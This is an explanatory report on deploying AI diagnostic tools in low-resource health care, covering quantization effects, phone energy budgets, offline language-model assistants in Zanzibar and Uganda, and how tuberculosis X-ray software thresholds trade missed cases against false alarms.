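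Sometimes a problem doesn't need a large network. Al Kafi, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EMFE*, sorted images of single red blood cells into malaria-infected and healthy using five hand-designed measurements, such as the colour of any dark spot. The method classified 94.6% of cells correctly, 1.7 to 2.4 points behind three neural networks, and ran 3.8 to 43 times faster on the same processor. But errors on single cells add up across a patient's many cells. When one flagged cell was enough to call a patient infected, the method cleared only 14% of healthy people. Requiring more flagged cells cleared all of them, but sensitivity fell by 12.7 points, mostly among patients with few parasites.

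### Why a compressed model needs a new accuracy test

Rounding changes a model's scores, and even a small change can move a patient across the threshold. Suppose a classifier flags scores above 0.50 and catches 90 of 100 ill patients, and 12 of those 90 score between 0.50 and 0.53. If the 8-bit version scores everyone 0.03 lower, it will catch only 78. The area under the curve will not change, because the patients are still in the same order, so a developer who checks only that figure will not notice the missed patients.

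In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, Kotla and Gomez (2026) trained four networks to separate malignant from benign lumps and calcium deposits on mammograms, then converted the networks to 8-bit precision. The F1 score falls sharply if a network stops flagging cancers.

| Network | Accuracy, 32 to 8 bits | Area under the curve | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.0% to 66.5% | 0.80 to 0.75 | 66.9 to 63.0 |
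| VGG-16 | 72.4% to 70.3% | 0.78 to 0.77 | 65.7 to 62.2 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69.5% to 68.5% | 0.78 to 0.72 | 65.1 to 51.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 71.7% to 65.3% | 0.77 to 0.73 | 61.3 to 23.7 |

Wide ResNet-50 lost only one point of accuracy but nearly 14 points of F1. The last network's F1 fell sharply, but by very different amounts across its three training runs. Kotla and Gomez suggest recalibrating both networks after conversion.

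Clinics seldom have the confirmed diagnoses needed to repeat such a test, so Kotla and Gomez propose a check that doesn't need them. It scores how similar the original and compressed models' probabilities are for the same image, with 1 meaning identical. The compressed models were right on only 26% to 45% of images with a similarity below 0.8, compared with 70% to 74% of the rest. The check is useful for catching gross failures, but it will miss many patients near the threshold. For example, if compression lowers a patient's probability of cancer from 0.55 to 0.45, a threshold of 0.50 no longer flags the patient, yet the similarity is 0.98.

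Other conversions do much less damage. Across nearly a million pairs of predictions in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the raw score typically changed by 0.0002, and the predictions that flipped were all close to the decision threshold. Converting only to 16 bits does even less damage. The brain-tumour classifier in *Quantized Machine Learning Models for Medical Imaging in Low-Resource Healthcare Settings* (2026) was 82.2% accurate at 32 bits and 82.4% at 16, with almost no change for any type of tumour.

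The results also depend on the software that does the conversion. Cruz Romero, Mercado Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *A Remote Smart Health Framework for Anemia Risk Stratification*, converted YOLOv8n, a small object-detection network that they used to locate fingernails in photographs. The 8-bit version took 21.5 milliseconds instead of 47 and found the nails just as reliably, but outlined them slightly less exactly. In *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026), the 8-bit version of the same network was about a quarter of the original size, but it ran more slowly and detected nothing, for reasons the researchers did not identify. Lower precision does not always make other models faster either: in 17 of the 104 measurements of crowd-counting models in *CrowdCC* (2026), the 8-bit version was slower than the 16-bit one, and in 13 of those 17 it also used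 more energy.

Language models tolerate quantization to 8 bits well, but their losses at 4 bits are less predictable. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At 8 bits, no model lost more than 1.9% of its score on multiple-choice medical questions. At 4 bits, the largest loss was 19.7%, in a model tuned on medical text, but its accuracy fell only from 21% to 17% on four-option questions, where guessing would get 25%. Another model lost 27% of its score on emergency cases, but this was based on only 19 cases, and Twagirayezu and Mitra treat the result as preliminary.

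The original model's sensitivity is not evidence of the compressed model's sensitivity. A developer has to run the exact file that will go on the phone, on that type of phone, using recordings from patients with known diagnoses, and count how many of the ill patients it flags at the chosen threshold.

### Energy for a day of 30 patients

Energy is power multiplied by time. One watt for one hour is one watt-hour (Wh), or 3,600 joules. A typical 5,000 milliamp-hour phone battery holds about 19 Wh.

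Ehsani and colleagues measured a model's share of the phone's energy use by logging the phone's voltage and current ten times a second and multiplying them to get the power. They then subtracted the phone's idle power and added up the rest over time. *MNN-AECS* (2025) found that 20 chatbot conversations used 6% to 25% of a phone's battery in under 15 minutes. At that rate, 30 conversations, one for each patient, would use 9% to 38%.

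The budget uses that measurement for the language model. For the image classifier, it uses about 0.35 seconds an image, the time the uncompressed YOLOv8n took on a four-thread processor in *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection*. The power figures for the screen, oximeter and classifier are assumptions.

| Item | Power | Time for 30 patients | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
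| Screen and the rest of the phone | 1 W | 10 minutes each, 5 hours | 5 Wh |
| Pulse oximeter | 0.1 W | 2 minutes each, 1 hour | 0.1 Wh |
| Image classifier, 3 images each | 5 W | 32 seconds | 0.04 Wh |
| Language model, 1 conversation each | 5 to 19 W | 22 minutes | 1.7 to 7.1 Wh |

Without the language model, the phone uses about 5.1 Wh over the day, or 27% of the battery, nearly all of it for the screen. The classifier uses less than 1% of that energy, so compressing it further would save memory and time but would not noticeably extend battery life. Dimming the screen would extend it noticeably. With the language model, the total rises to between 6.8 and 12.2 Wh, or 36% to 64% of a new battery. At the upper figure, a battery that holds half its original charge would run out before the end of the day.

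Thirty patients is a busy day for a clinic or screening event. A community health worker making home visits sees far fewer, so the model would use far less energy.

The choice of model affects energy use more than the fine details of compression. Ehsani and colleagues found little difference in energy between two 4-bit formats, but large differences between models. A phone uses less energy sending a question to a server than answering it itself, but this requires a signal. In a test of a text-editing feature reported in *EnerInfer* (2026), the phone drew more than 1.38 times as much power when it did the work itself.

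Clinic computers have bigger batteries and can run bigger models. In *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception*, a Jetson board used 943 joules (0.26 Wh) to answer one question with a 12-billion-parameter model. At that rate, thirty questions would use 7.9 Wh, and a 50 Wh laptop battery would last for about 190 questions if it powered nothing else.

### Charging, poor electricity and heat

Many health facilities can't reliably recharge devices. Cruz Romero and colleagues cite estimates that 433 million people in poorer countries depend on facilities with no electricity, and another 478 million on facilities with an unreliable supply. They also cite a WHO estimate that poor-quality electricity causes about a third of medical device failures. Surges and low voltage damage chargers and batteries, so a programme needs surge protection and spare chargers as well as a power source.

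A small solar panel can power the phone. With four hours of good sun and 40% losses, a 5 W panel would deliver 12 Wh, about what the heaviest day in the budget uses. Several cloudy days in a row would leave the worker short of power, and a panel of that size could not also power an ultrasound probe.

Heat is a separate problem because phones slow down when they get too hot. Processor temperatures reached 80 °C during the conversations in *MNN-AECS*, and the phone in *EnerInfer* kept getting hotter when one task followed another. Ehsani and colleagues avoided the slowdown by letting the phone sit idle for 200 seconds between runs and keeping its battery above 80%, so their timings are a best case. A worker with a queue of patients on a hot afternoon would wait longer for each answer, and few published tests reproduce those conditions.

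### Records and updates on phones that are rarely online

An offline app still has to exchange information with the health system occasionally. Cruz Romero and colleagues describe a common design, called store and forward, for a clinic device that keeps patient records and estimates anaemia from photographs of fingernails.

1. The device saves each result in its own encrypted database, with the time, the units and the version of the model that produced it.
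2. It adds the result to a queue.
3. When it finds a connection, a separate program sends the queue to the central system.
4. If the connection drops, the records stay on the device and the program tries again later.

The worker can carry on without noticing whether there is a network. Cruz Romero and colleagues have not yet measured how well the synchronisation performs, and the anaemia estimates are weak. The best model's typical error was 1.9 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre on 50 test patients, and the models tended to overestimate haemoglobin in anaemic people, which leads to missed cases.

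A patient may reach the clinic before a delayed record does, so the worker still has to write a referral note. A supervisor who receives data monthly may also take weeks to notice that a model has started flagging too few children in one district.

Model updates also have to reach the phone. At one megabit a second, a 3.5 MB classifier downloads in under half a minute, while the 4.3 GB that MAM-AI needs would take about nine and a half hours. MAM-AI's installer can copy the files from a USB stick or memory card instead. Some phones will miss an update however it is delivered, and a district will then have two versions of a model in use at once, so every record needs to include the version number. The threshold also has to be in the same package as the model, because a new model with the old threshold could have a different sensitivity from the one its developers tested.

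Models need updates because patients, equipment and illnesses change. Pavan and colleagues survey about 70 attempts to let microcontrollers keep learning after release. They describe obstacles that are serious for triage, since the device rarely receives the correct answer for the cases it sees and nobody can check the changed model before it goes into use. Retraining centrally and sending out a tested version is slower but much easier to check.

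### MAM-AI in Zanzibar

The language model tested in Kenyan clinics runs on a remote server. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant that runs entirely on an Android device, for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, Tanzania. These are government nurses with some midwifery training, so they have considerably more training than community health workers. They work with unreliable connections and long guidelines.

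The app uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that it looks up relevant text before it writes an answer.

1. A model with 300 million parameters converts the nurse's question into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The app compares this list with stored lists for 63,650 passages from 87 guideline documents and picks the three closest.
3. It gives the question and the three passages to Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits.
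4. The model writes an answer with references to the passages, which the nurse can open and check.

The app needs a device with at least 6 GB of RAM. On a tablet with one of the fastest mobile chips, the typical answer took 43 seconds on the main processor and 19 seconds on the graphics processor. Ren measured these times before changing the app's instructions to the model. The new instructions produce fuller answers, so waits are now longer, and they will be longer still on cheaper devices.

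#### Test results

Ren tested the app on 312 written cases from Kenyan primary care. A larger language model compared each of the app's answers with the key facts in an expert's answer and rated how much harm the app's answer could do.

| Model | Key facts given | Answers that only deferred to a doctor | Potentially harmful | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, original instructions | 14% | 33% | 13% | 0 |
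| Gemma 4 E4B, new instructions (in the app) | 28% | 3% | 16% | 1 |
| Gemma 3n E4B, new instructions | 35% | 1% | 31% | 11 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters, new instructions | 42% | 0% | 13% | 0 |

The original version was safe mostly because its answers contained so little. New instructions to give first-line treatment before advising referral doubled the useful content but made potentially harmful answers slightly more common. Gemma 3n, an older model of the same size, gave more key facts but also made serious mistakes. It recommended ceftriaxone for a jaundiced newborn, in whom the drug can cause brain damage, and about a tenth of the correct penicillin dose for syphilis. Ren chose the safer model, whose one answer labeled "dangerous" was standard first aid for a choking child.

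The chosen version still leaves out nearly three-quarters of the key facts, and about one answer in six is potentially harmful. These ratings are also uncertain. On a separate set of answers that doctors had marked, the judging model agreed with 84% of the doctors' "met" verdicts but only 68% of their "not met" ones, so it sometimes gives credit where the doctors did not. A second language model rechecked only the answers flagged as dangerous, so the test does not measure how many dangerous answers were missed.

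The most surprising result was that the model gave 33% of the key facts without any retrieved guideline passages and 28% with them. Better search software found more relevant passages but did not improve the answers. The wording of a question could make a large difference, however. When Ren asked about a pregnant woman with "severe nausea", the app found a treatment passage and named several drugs. When the question used the medical term for the same condition, "hyperemesis gravidarum", the app retrieved a definition and a student exercise and named no drug. Ren keeps the retrieval step because it lets a nurse trace an answer to its source.

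The model gave 33% of the key facts when stored at 4 or 8 bits and 32% at 16 bits, so 4-bit storage did not cause the low score. A larger model would help more, but the best results came at around 30 billion parameters, which is far too large for a phone.

#### A failure at 16-bit precision

Compressing the stored parameters did little harm, but the 16-bit arithmetic that the tablet's graphics processor uses by default caused a complete failure. Once the question, passages and answer together passed about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), the model printed asterisks endlessly, and the same input produced the same result every time. The main processor, which calculates in 32 bits, handled that input normally, and so did the graphics processor when Ren forced it to use 32 bits.

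Ren fixed this by capping the total at 4,096 tokens. The alternative, 32-bit arithmetic on the graphics processor, made long questions 21% to 34% slower. A nurse would notice a row of asterisks but might miss a slightly wrong score from a classifier. However, a developer who tested only short questions, or only on the main processor, would have missed the failure.

#### What nobody has tested

No nurse has used MAM-AI with a patient. The planned study in Zanzibar did not go ahead because project funding was late. Clinicians have not reviewed the answers, and Ren has no clinical training and could not confirm the medical judgements. The app works only in English, although its users' patients and colleagues speak Swahili. Ren withdrew an earlier bilingual version because nobody had tested its safety. Nobody has measured battery use, heat over a full shift, or speed on the cheaper phones that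 clinics would probably buy.

### MedGemma in Uganda

An offline assistant has reached health workers in Uganda, though this account comes from its developers and Google, which makes the underlying model. Google's *Offline MedGemma deployment for health workers in rural uganda* describes EaseHealth, an Android app from Crane AI Labs that runs MedGemma 4B, a medical language model similar in size to MAM-AI's, alongside a speech-recognition model. The app draws on Uganda's national clinical guidelines. It lists warning signs and suggests checks, with a confidence score. It gives no drug doses, so it cannot make the kind of error Ren found in Gemma 3n.

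Crane AI Labs' app takes 40 seconds to answer on a Samsung A16 with 8 GB of memory, once the model has loaded. The company tested it for five days at 15 health facilities in Luweero District, where 268 health workers agreed to take part and recorded at least 87 assessments, all offline. That is too few to show whether the app improves decisions, and there was no comparison group. The developers also report that better instructions and filtering cut false statements by 62%, but without the starting rate, we can't tell how many remain.

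Google gives the example of a four-hour delivery in which the app flagged possible eclampsia, a dangerous condition with seizures. The midwife checked, ruled it out and delivered the baby safely. She used the app sensibly, but the warning was a false alarm. A further round of work is due to test clinical accuracy and add local languages.

The main obstacle to wider use was that most of the health workers' own phones did not have enough memory to run the model. Crane AI Labs is trying to shrink it to fit phones with 4 GB. Ren's results suggest that this could make harmful answers more common. Without retrieved passages, 26% of answers from a 2-billion-parameter model that fits such phones were harmful, compared with 16% from the 4-billion-parameter one.

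## Missed cases and the choice of threshold

A model's score affects a patient's care only after a programme decides which scores count as a flag and what the health worker must do when a patient is flagged. These choices matter as much as the model's accuracy, because they determine what happens to the ill patients the model misses.

### Adding referrals or cancelling them

A hypothetical community health worker refers 60% of severely ill patients and correctly leaves 90% of the others at home. The programme gives this worker a tool with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity. The table shows the results of applying four referral rules to 10,000 patients, 100 of them severely ill. These results assume that the worker and the tool err independently, so a patient misjudged by one is no more likely to be misjudged by the other.

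| Who gets a referral | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ill patients missed | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone the worker flags | 60% | 90% | 40 | 990 |
| Anyone the tool flags | 85% | 85% | 15 | 1,485 |
| Anyone either of them flags | 94% | 76.5% | 6 | 2,327 |
| Only those both of them flag | 51% | 98.5% | 49 | 149 |

If a flag from either the worker or the tool is enough for referral, an ill patient stays at home only when both miss the illness, which happens to 0.40 × 0.15, or 6%, of ill patients. A healthy patient stays at home only when neither flags them, which happens to 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%, of healthy patients. If referral requires both flags, only 0.60 × 0.85, or 51%, of ill patients are referred.

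The tool misses 15 ill patients under either rule, but the consequences differ. If it can only add referrals, the worker still refers nine of the 15, and the other six would have stayed at home without the tool too. The tool then does harm mainly when the lack of a flag falsely reassures a worker who would otherwise have referred the patient. If the tool can cancel referrals, the nine patients the worker would have referred go home because of it. A worker who never refers an unflagged patient is in effect letting the tool cancel referrals, even if the programme intended it only to add them.

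In the example, the added referrals include 34 ill patients and 1,337 healthy people, or about 39 healthy people for each ill patient. Each healthy person's family loses a day or a bus fare, and a crowded clinic may take longer to see the children who are ill.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A child with few visible signs may also have a nearly normal recording, so the worker and the tool will tend to miss the same children. If their misses overlapped as much as possible, referral on either flag would find 85% of ill patients, instead of the 94% expected from independent errors, and requiring both flags would find 60%. If their misses overlapped as little as possible, the figures would be 100% and 45%. To learn where it falls between these limits, a programme has to record the worker's judgement before the worker sees the tool's score.

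The tool should not be able to override some findings. In an iCCM visit, these are the danger signs and, where the worker has an oximeter, an oxygen saturation below 90%. WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) similarly instructs that anyone with signs or symptoms of tuberculosis should go straight to a diagnostic test.

Results from a clinic in Maputo, Mozambique, show the danger of ignoring that advice. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* compares CAD scores with recorded diagnoses among patients with advanced HIV. At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, the software missed 58 of 116 people with tuberculosis, and about one in three unflagged patients had the disease. The exact rate is uncertain because a laboratory had confirmed only 24 of the 116 diagnoses, as Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) point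 out in *Beyond overall accuracy*. Advanced HIV can make tuberculosis look less typical on an X-ray, and Chen and colleagues conclude that a low score should never delay a test that such a patient needs.

### What lowering the threshold buys

The best evidence on thresholds comes from CAD for tuberculosis, because the software scores every X-ray and a laboratory test can then show who was ill. WHO recommends it only for people aged 15 and over, and teams that use it usually have a radiographer and a portable X-ray machine. But the same trade-off applies to any classifier a community health worker might carry.

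Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, analysed the X-rays of 52,835 people in Uganda. The team put up tents near health facilities, markets and transport hubs around Kampala and invited anyone aged 15 or over for screening, with or without symptoms. A CAD program called qXR scored each X-ray from 0 to 1 on the spot. People above the threshold gave a sample of sputum (coughed-up mucus) for Xpert, a test that detects the DNA of tuberculosis bacteria. The team lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 after a month and to 0.1 four months later.

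| Score | People with a valid Xpert result | Positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.19 | 2,166 | 17 | 0.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.49 | 2,421 | 38 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 to 0.89 | 1,482 | 55 | 3.7% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 1,148 | 272 | 23.7% |

Only 2.9% of people who scored between 0.5 and 0.59 had tuberculosis, so the score is not a probability. Most cases scored above 0.9, so a programme could find them with few tests. The rest were spread thinly among people with only slightly abnormal X-rays.

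Sung and colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 79.1% and a specificity of 94.8% at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.1, sensitivity rose to 89.9% and specificity fell to 83.6%. The next table applies these figures to 10,000 people, 1% of whom have tuberculosis.

| Threshold | Cases flagged | Cases missed | False alarms | Chance that a flagged person has tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79 | 21 | 515 | 13% |
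| 0.1 | 90 | 10 | 1,624 | 5% |

The lower threshold finds about 11 more cases but causes about 1,100 more false alarms, or roughly 100 for each extra case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a programme considers a missed case compared with a needless test. If a missed case is B times as bad, the programme should test everyone whose chance of having the disease is above 1 ÷ (1 + B). A programme that would accept 49 needless tests to find one case should test anyone with at least a 2% chance, which in Uganda would cover people scoring above about 0.5. A programme that would accept 99 should test anyone with at least a 1% chance, which corresponds to a much lower score.

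The benefit of a low threshold also depends on the confirming test, which can be wrong too. Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect for South Africa in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*. They used CAD4TB, a program that scores X-rays from 0 to 100, and again assumed that 100 of 10,000 people had tuberculosis.

| Who gets an Xpert test | Tests | Cases found | People wrongly diagnosed |
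|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 65 | 198 |
| Scores of 5 or more | 5,545 | 59 | 109 |
| Scores of 24 or more | 2,987 | 50 | 58 |
| Scores of 50 or more | 1,082 | 40 | 20 |

Even testing everyone finds only 65 of the 100 cases, because one Xpert test misses about a third of them. With a condition this rare, testing everyone also wrongly diagnoses 198 healthy people, who may then take months of drugs they do not need. Lowering the threshold from 24 to 5 finds nine more cases, but it takes about 2,560 more tests and wrongly diagnoses 51 more healthy people.

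High thresholds tend to miss the people least likely to infect others, though anyone missed is still ill. Scott and colleagues classed 44 people with tuberculosis as probably infectious because they had bacteria in their sputum or coughed-out air, or cavities in their lungs. All 44 scored above 5, and 41 scored above 17. This slightly overstates the software's performance, because cavities were part of the definition and are easy to see on an X-ray.

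### The people nobody tested

The Ugandan sensitivity figures depend on a guess about how many cases were missed. Sung and colleagues did not request sputum from the 43,886 people (83%) who scored below 0.1. Some of them must have had tuberculosis, but nobody knows how many. This is verification bias, which arises when only flagged people get the confirming test, so missed cases go uncounted.

The sensitivity estimate depends on how many untested people are assumed to have had tuberculosis. In the study, 382 people tested positive. If 0.1% of the 43,886 untested people also had tuberculosis, the team missed about 44 cases, and the threshold of 0.1 caught 382 of 426, or roughly 90%. If 0.3% did, the team missed about 132, and the threshold caught 382 of 514, or roughly 74%. Sung and colleagues' calculation, which allows for people who cannot produce sputum, gives 89.9% and 74.5%. At a threshold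 of 0.5, the same change in the assumption lowers sensitivity from 79.1% to 65.6%. Specificity barely changes, because even 132 cases are very few among nearly 44,000 people.

A study that ignored the untested people would report 100% sensitivity at a threshold of 0.1, because it could not count anyone who scored below 0.1 as a missed case.

Another Ugandan study, in which everyone had an Xpert test, gives some support to the assumption of 0.1%. The 0.3% figure is the estimated prevalence for all of Uganda, which is probably too high for people with nearly clear X-rays. However, the team set up some of its tents in places where it expected a lot of tuberculosis. The true sensitivity is probably nearer 90% than 75%, but the study cannot confirm this.

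Testing some of the unflagged people would replace the guess with a measurement. Chen and colleagues recommend testing either everyone or a random sample of those below the threshold, and weighting each case in the sample by the number of people it represents. If the team tests one unflagged person in 20 and finds three cases, it counts them as 60. The sample has to be large, though. Among 2,000 unflagged Ugandans, a team would expect two cases if the rate were 0.1% and six if it were 0.3%, and chance could easily hide that difference. Among 10,000, it would expect 10 or 30, which are much easier to tell apart.

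Selective testing can also make a tool look worse than it is. Many studies include only people who had a sputum test, and programmes mostly test people with symptoms or abnormal X-rays. This leaves out thousands of healthy people with clear X-rays, whom the software would have classified correctly. Sung and colleagues report a specificity of 83.6% for qXR, compared with just under 50% to 62% in three earlier studies at a sensitivity of 90%. They attribute much of the gap to this difference in who was counted. Chen and colleagues describe a national survey in Lesotho in which the estimated prevalence of tuberculosis moved from 0.83% to 2.72% depending on how people without a confirming test were handled.

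The confirming test can also hide missed cases. Macpherson, Kik and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software*, studied 483 adults in Khayelitsha, South Africa, who lived with someone who had drug-resistant tuberculosis. Everyone had an X-ray, and the team tried to collect three sputum samples from each person, whatever the X-ray showed. Participants inhaled a salty mist before the second and third samples to help them cough up mucus. The team found 23 people with tuberculosis at the start of the study. Testing one ordinary sample with Xpert, as most programmes do, would have found only seven of them.

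Some apparent false alarms were therefore real cases. More than 30% of the people whom CAD flagged but whose ordinary sample was negative were later diagnosed, either from the extra samples or during several years of follow-up. Some of those who fell ill later may not have had the disease when they were X-rayed, and people who share a home with a tuberculosis patient have an unusually high risk. Still, a programme that sends flagged people home after one negative test will miss cases that the software flagged correctly.

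### Fitting the threshold to the laboratory

WHO advises programmes to set their own thresholds, but many lack the resources for a full study. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method that Médecins Sans Frontières used in Tondo, a very crowded and poor district of Manila. A truck with a digital X-ray machine visited different neighbourhoods about three times a week, and CAD4TB scored the X-rays.

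1. Before the software arrived, radiologists on the truck had referred 224 of 641 people (35%) for a sputum test. The team ran the same 641 X-rays through CAD4TB and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27, so a threshold of 27 would refer as many people as the radiologists had. The team chose 25 to miss fewer cases at the start.
2. The laboratory could handle 30 referrals a day from CAD, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day. The software could therefore flag at most about 35% of people.
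3. In the first two weeks, the threshold of 25 flagged 37.5%, and the team raised it to 28.
4. After eight months at 28, the team checked the lowest scores it was still testing. Only seven of 473 people who scored between 28 and 31 had tuberculosis (1.5%), compared with 12 of 347 who scored between 32 and 35 (3.5%). The team raised the threshold to 32, and the share of people flagged fell to 25%.

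By the team's count, raising the threshold from 28 to 32 saved 402 tests and would have missed seven of 340 cases, or about 57 tests saved per missed case. That is close to the 50 tests per case in Sung and colleagues' main analysis, although the Manila team arrived at its figure by considering laboratory capacity. A threshold of 60, which Carnimeo and colleagues give as the manufacturer's recommendation, would have saved 1,579 tests and missed 88 of the 340 cases (26%).

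Limited laboratory capacity affects patients as well as budgets. Many people in Tondo move for work, for example at the port, and staff worried that those who waited long for a result would leave before it came. Flagging too many people could therefore reduce the number treated. To increase capacity, the team bought two more Xpert machines and hired technicians to run them.

The method's main weakness is that it cannot measure how many people it misses. Carnimeo and colleagues report sensitivities of 96% and 97% at their thresholds, but these describe only people whose scores were above the threshold. The 340 cases also exclude anyone who scored below 28. In Scott and colleagues' South African data, the same version of the software found only 76% of cases at a threshold of 24. The populations differ, but the Manila figures are not evidence that the software found 96% of the tuberculosis in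 Tondo.

A second safeguard is to test people with symptoms whatever their score. In Manila, anyone with a cough of two weeks or more, coughed-up blood, fever, weight loss or night sweats gave sputum. The Ugandan team did not test people on symptoms alone. Of the 43,886 Ugandans who scored below 0.1, 17,876 had reported a cough, fever, night sweats or weight loss in the past month. A programme that tests everyone with a symptom would have tested these people, but not the 4,121 who had no symptoms and scored 0.1 or more on qXR.

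Cancelling the tests may have been a reasonable saving. If 0.1% of those 17,876 people had tuberculosis, testing them all would have found about 18 cases, or one per 1,000 tests. But people with symptoms probably have a higher risk than others with the same score, and nobody tested this group to check.

### One threshold or several

The same score can correspond to a different chance of tuberculosis in different people. In the Ugandan study, men were four times as likely as women to have confirmed tuberculosis. People aged 40 and over were no more likely to have it than younger people, but were nearly three times as likely to have an abnormal X-ray, probably because of old infections and other lung disease. A score of 0.5 therefore indicates a higher chance of tuberculosis in a young man than in an older woman.

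For each group, Sung and colleagues fitted a curve showing how the chance of a positive Xpert test rose with the score. They then read off the score at which that chance reached 1% or 2%.

| Group | Score for a 1% chance | Score for a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 15 to 39 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Men aged 40 and over | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Women aged 15 to 39 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Women aged 40 and over | 0.44 | 0.89 |

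The software found 76.9% of cases with the four thresholds in the right-hand column and 75.0% with a single threshold of 0.65. The share of false alarms was the same, so the software found the extra cases without more tests for healthy people. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and it shrank to one percentage point (p = 0.21) when the team included people from the first months of the study.

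The gain is also unevenly shared. Separate thresholds find more cases overall because they move tests from groups where tuberculosis is rarer to groups where it is more common, but a programme that adopts them will miss more older women who have it. For example, an older woman with tuberculosis and a score of 0.8 gets a test under the single threshold but not under the four separate ones.

For some groups, no threshold works well. Scott and colleagues found that CAD4TB was less reliable at ranking ill people above healthy ones in people with HIV (an area under the curve of 0.76, compared with 0.85 without HIV), people over 55 (0.76 against 0.85), people who had had tuberculosis before (0.77 against 0.84) and people without symptoms (0.79 against 0.85), who make up much of a community screening programme. Old scars are a particular problem. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which two CAD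 programs, set to find about 90% of cases, correctly cleared around 60% of people with no history of tuberculosis but only 22% to 24% of those who had had it. Raising the threshold for people with scars would reduce false alarms but miss some people whose disease had returned. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the new X-ray with an old one, which is possible only if a clinic has kept the old one.

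### Why a threshold does not travel

*A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven CAD products on the same X-rays from 3,901 adults. They had coughed for at least two weeks and visited outpatient clinics in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda or Vietnam. With each product set to find 90% of tuberculosis cases, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. Among 1,000 patients without tuberculosis, the best product (CAD4TB) would therefore raise 265 false alarms and the worst 691. Only CAD4TB, qXR and INSIGHT CXR had a specificity of at least 70%, the minimum target for this use.

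Accuracy at a common threshold varied between countries and patient groups. Setting a separate threshold for each group made the results more even, except for people with HIV, people aged 50 and over, and people who had previously had tuberculosis. These are much the same groups as in Scott and colleagues' study.

A threshold chosen for one product may not suit another. Chen and colleagues describe a South African comparison of 12 products in which, at a threshold score of 0.5, one product found fewer than half of the cases and another found 89%. Scores can also shift between versions of the same product. After an update to INSIGHT CXR, the median score in one set of X-rays rose from 0.35 to 0.61. A clinic that kept its old threshold would have sent about 40% more healthy people for tests, because specificity would have fallen from 45.8% to 23.1%. A change of device can have a similar effect.

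Published thresholds for version 7 of CAD4TB vary widely. Scott and colleagues needed a threshold of 5 to find 90% of cases, and they cite a survey in Lesotho that needed 9. The Manila team chose 32. Reports of the default threshold also differ. Scott and colleagues give the developer's threshold as 50, Carnimeo and colleagues give the manufacturer's as 60, and Macpherson and colleagues write that the manufacturer does not specify one. In the South African data, a threshold of 50 gave a sensitivity of 62.1%, so a programme there that installed the software with that threshold would miss nearly four in ten cases.

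### What accuracy is good enough

WHO's targets of 2025 describe three kinds of screening test for tuberculosis and set a minimum and an ideal accuracy for each.

| Kind of test | Minimum sensitivity and specificity | Ideal sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One accurate test before diagnosis | 90% and 80% | 95% and 95% |
| A sensitive test, with another screening test before or after it | 90% and 60% | 95% and 85% |
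| A very specific test for places that other tests do not reach | 60% and 98% | 70% and 98% |

WHO derived its figures from two aims. About 5% of the people sent for a diagnostic test should have tuberculosis, and the whole sequence of tests should find at least 60% of the cases in the population. The minimum figures roughly meet these aims where 1% of people have the disease, except that the very specific test finds only 50% of cases. The ideal figures are for places where 0.25% have it. None of the tests WHO modelled could meet both aims where 0.1% have it.

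A test that misses 40% of cases can still be the best choice if it is cheap and easy to carry, because it can reach more people. If 1% of people have the condition, a test with 60% sensitivity that reaches 20,000 people will flag 120 of the 200 cases among them, while a test with 90% sensitivity that reaches only 10,000 will flag 90 of 100. The same reasoning could apply to a model on a community health worker's phone, provided that the worker does not treat an unflagged result as proof of health.

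Whether CAD meets the targets depends on the study. In Uganda, CAD at a threshold of 0.1 came within a fraction of a point of the minimum for a single accurate test, if the assumption about untested people is right. In South Africa, CAD4TB had a specificity of only 44.9% at a sensitivity of 90%, too low for any of the three uses. The best product in the seven-country comparison had a specificity of 73.5%, enough for one step of a two-step sequence. These studies counted different people, so differences between their results are weak evidence that one product is better than another. Worodria and colleagues' ranking is more reliable because all seven products scored the same patients.

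### Why rare conditions defeat validation

To measure a tool's sensitivity, a study needs people who have the condition. The number required comes from a standard formula

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the expected sensitivity, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 gives the usual 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five points, n = 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0025, or about 138 confirmed cases. Scott and colleagues used the same figure, from WHO's guide to setting CAD thresholds, as their minimum.

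Finding 138 cases is difficult when the condition is rare. In a clinic where a fifth of the patients with a cough have tuberculosis, about 700 patients are enough. Severe illness is much rarer among the children community health workers see. If 0.3% of them are severely ill, close to the rate of dangerously low oxygen that Awasthi and colleagues found at rural clinics in northern India, the study needs about 46,000 children.

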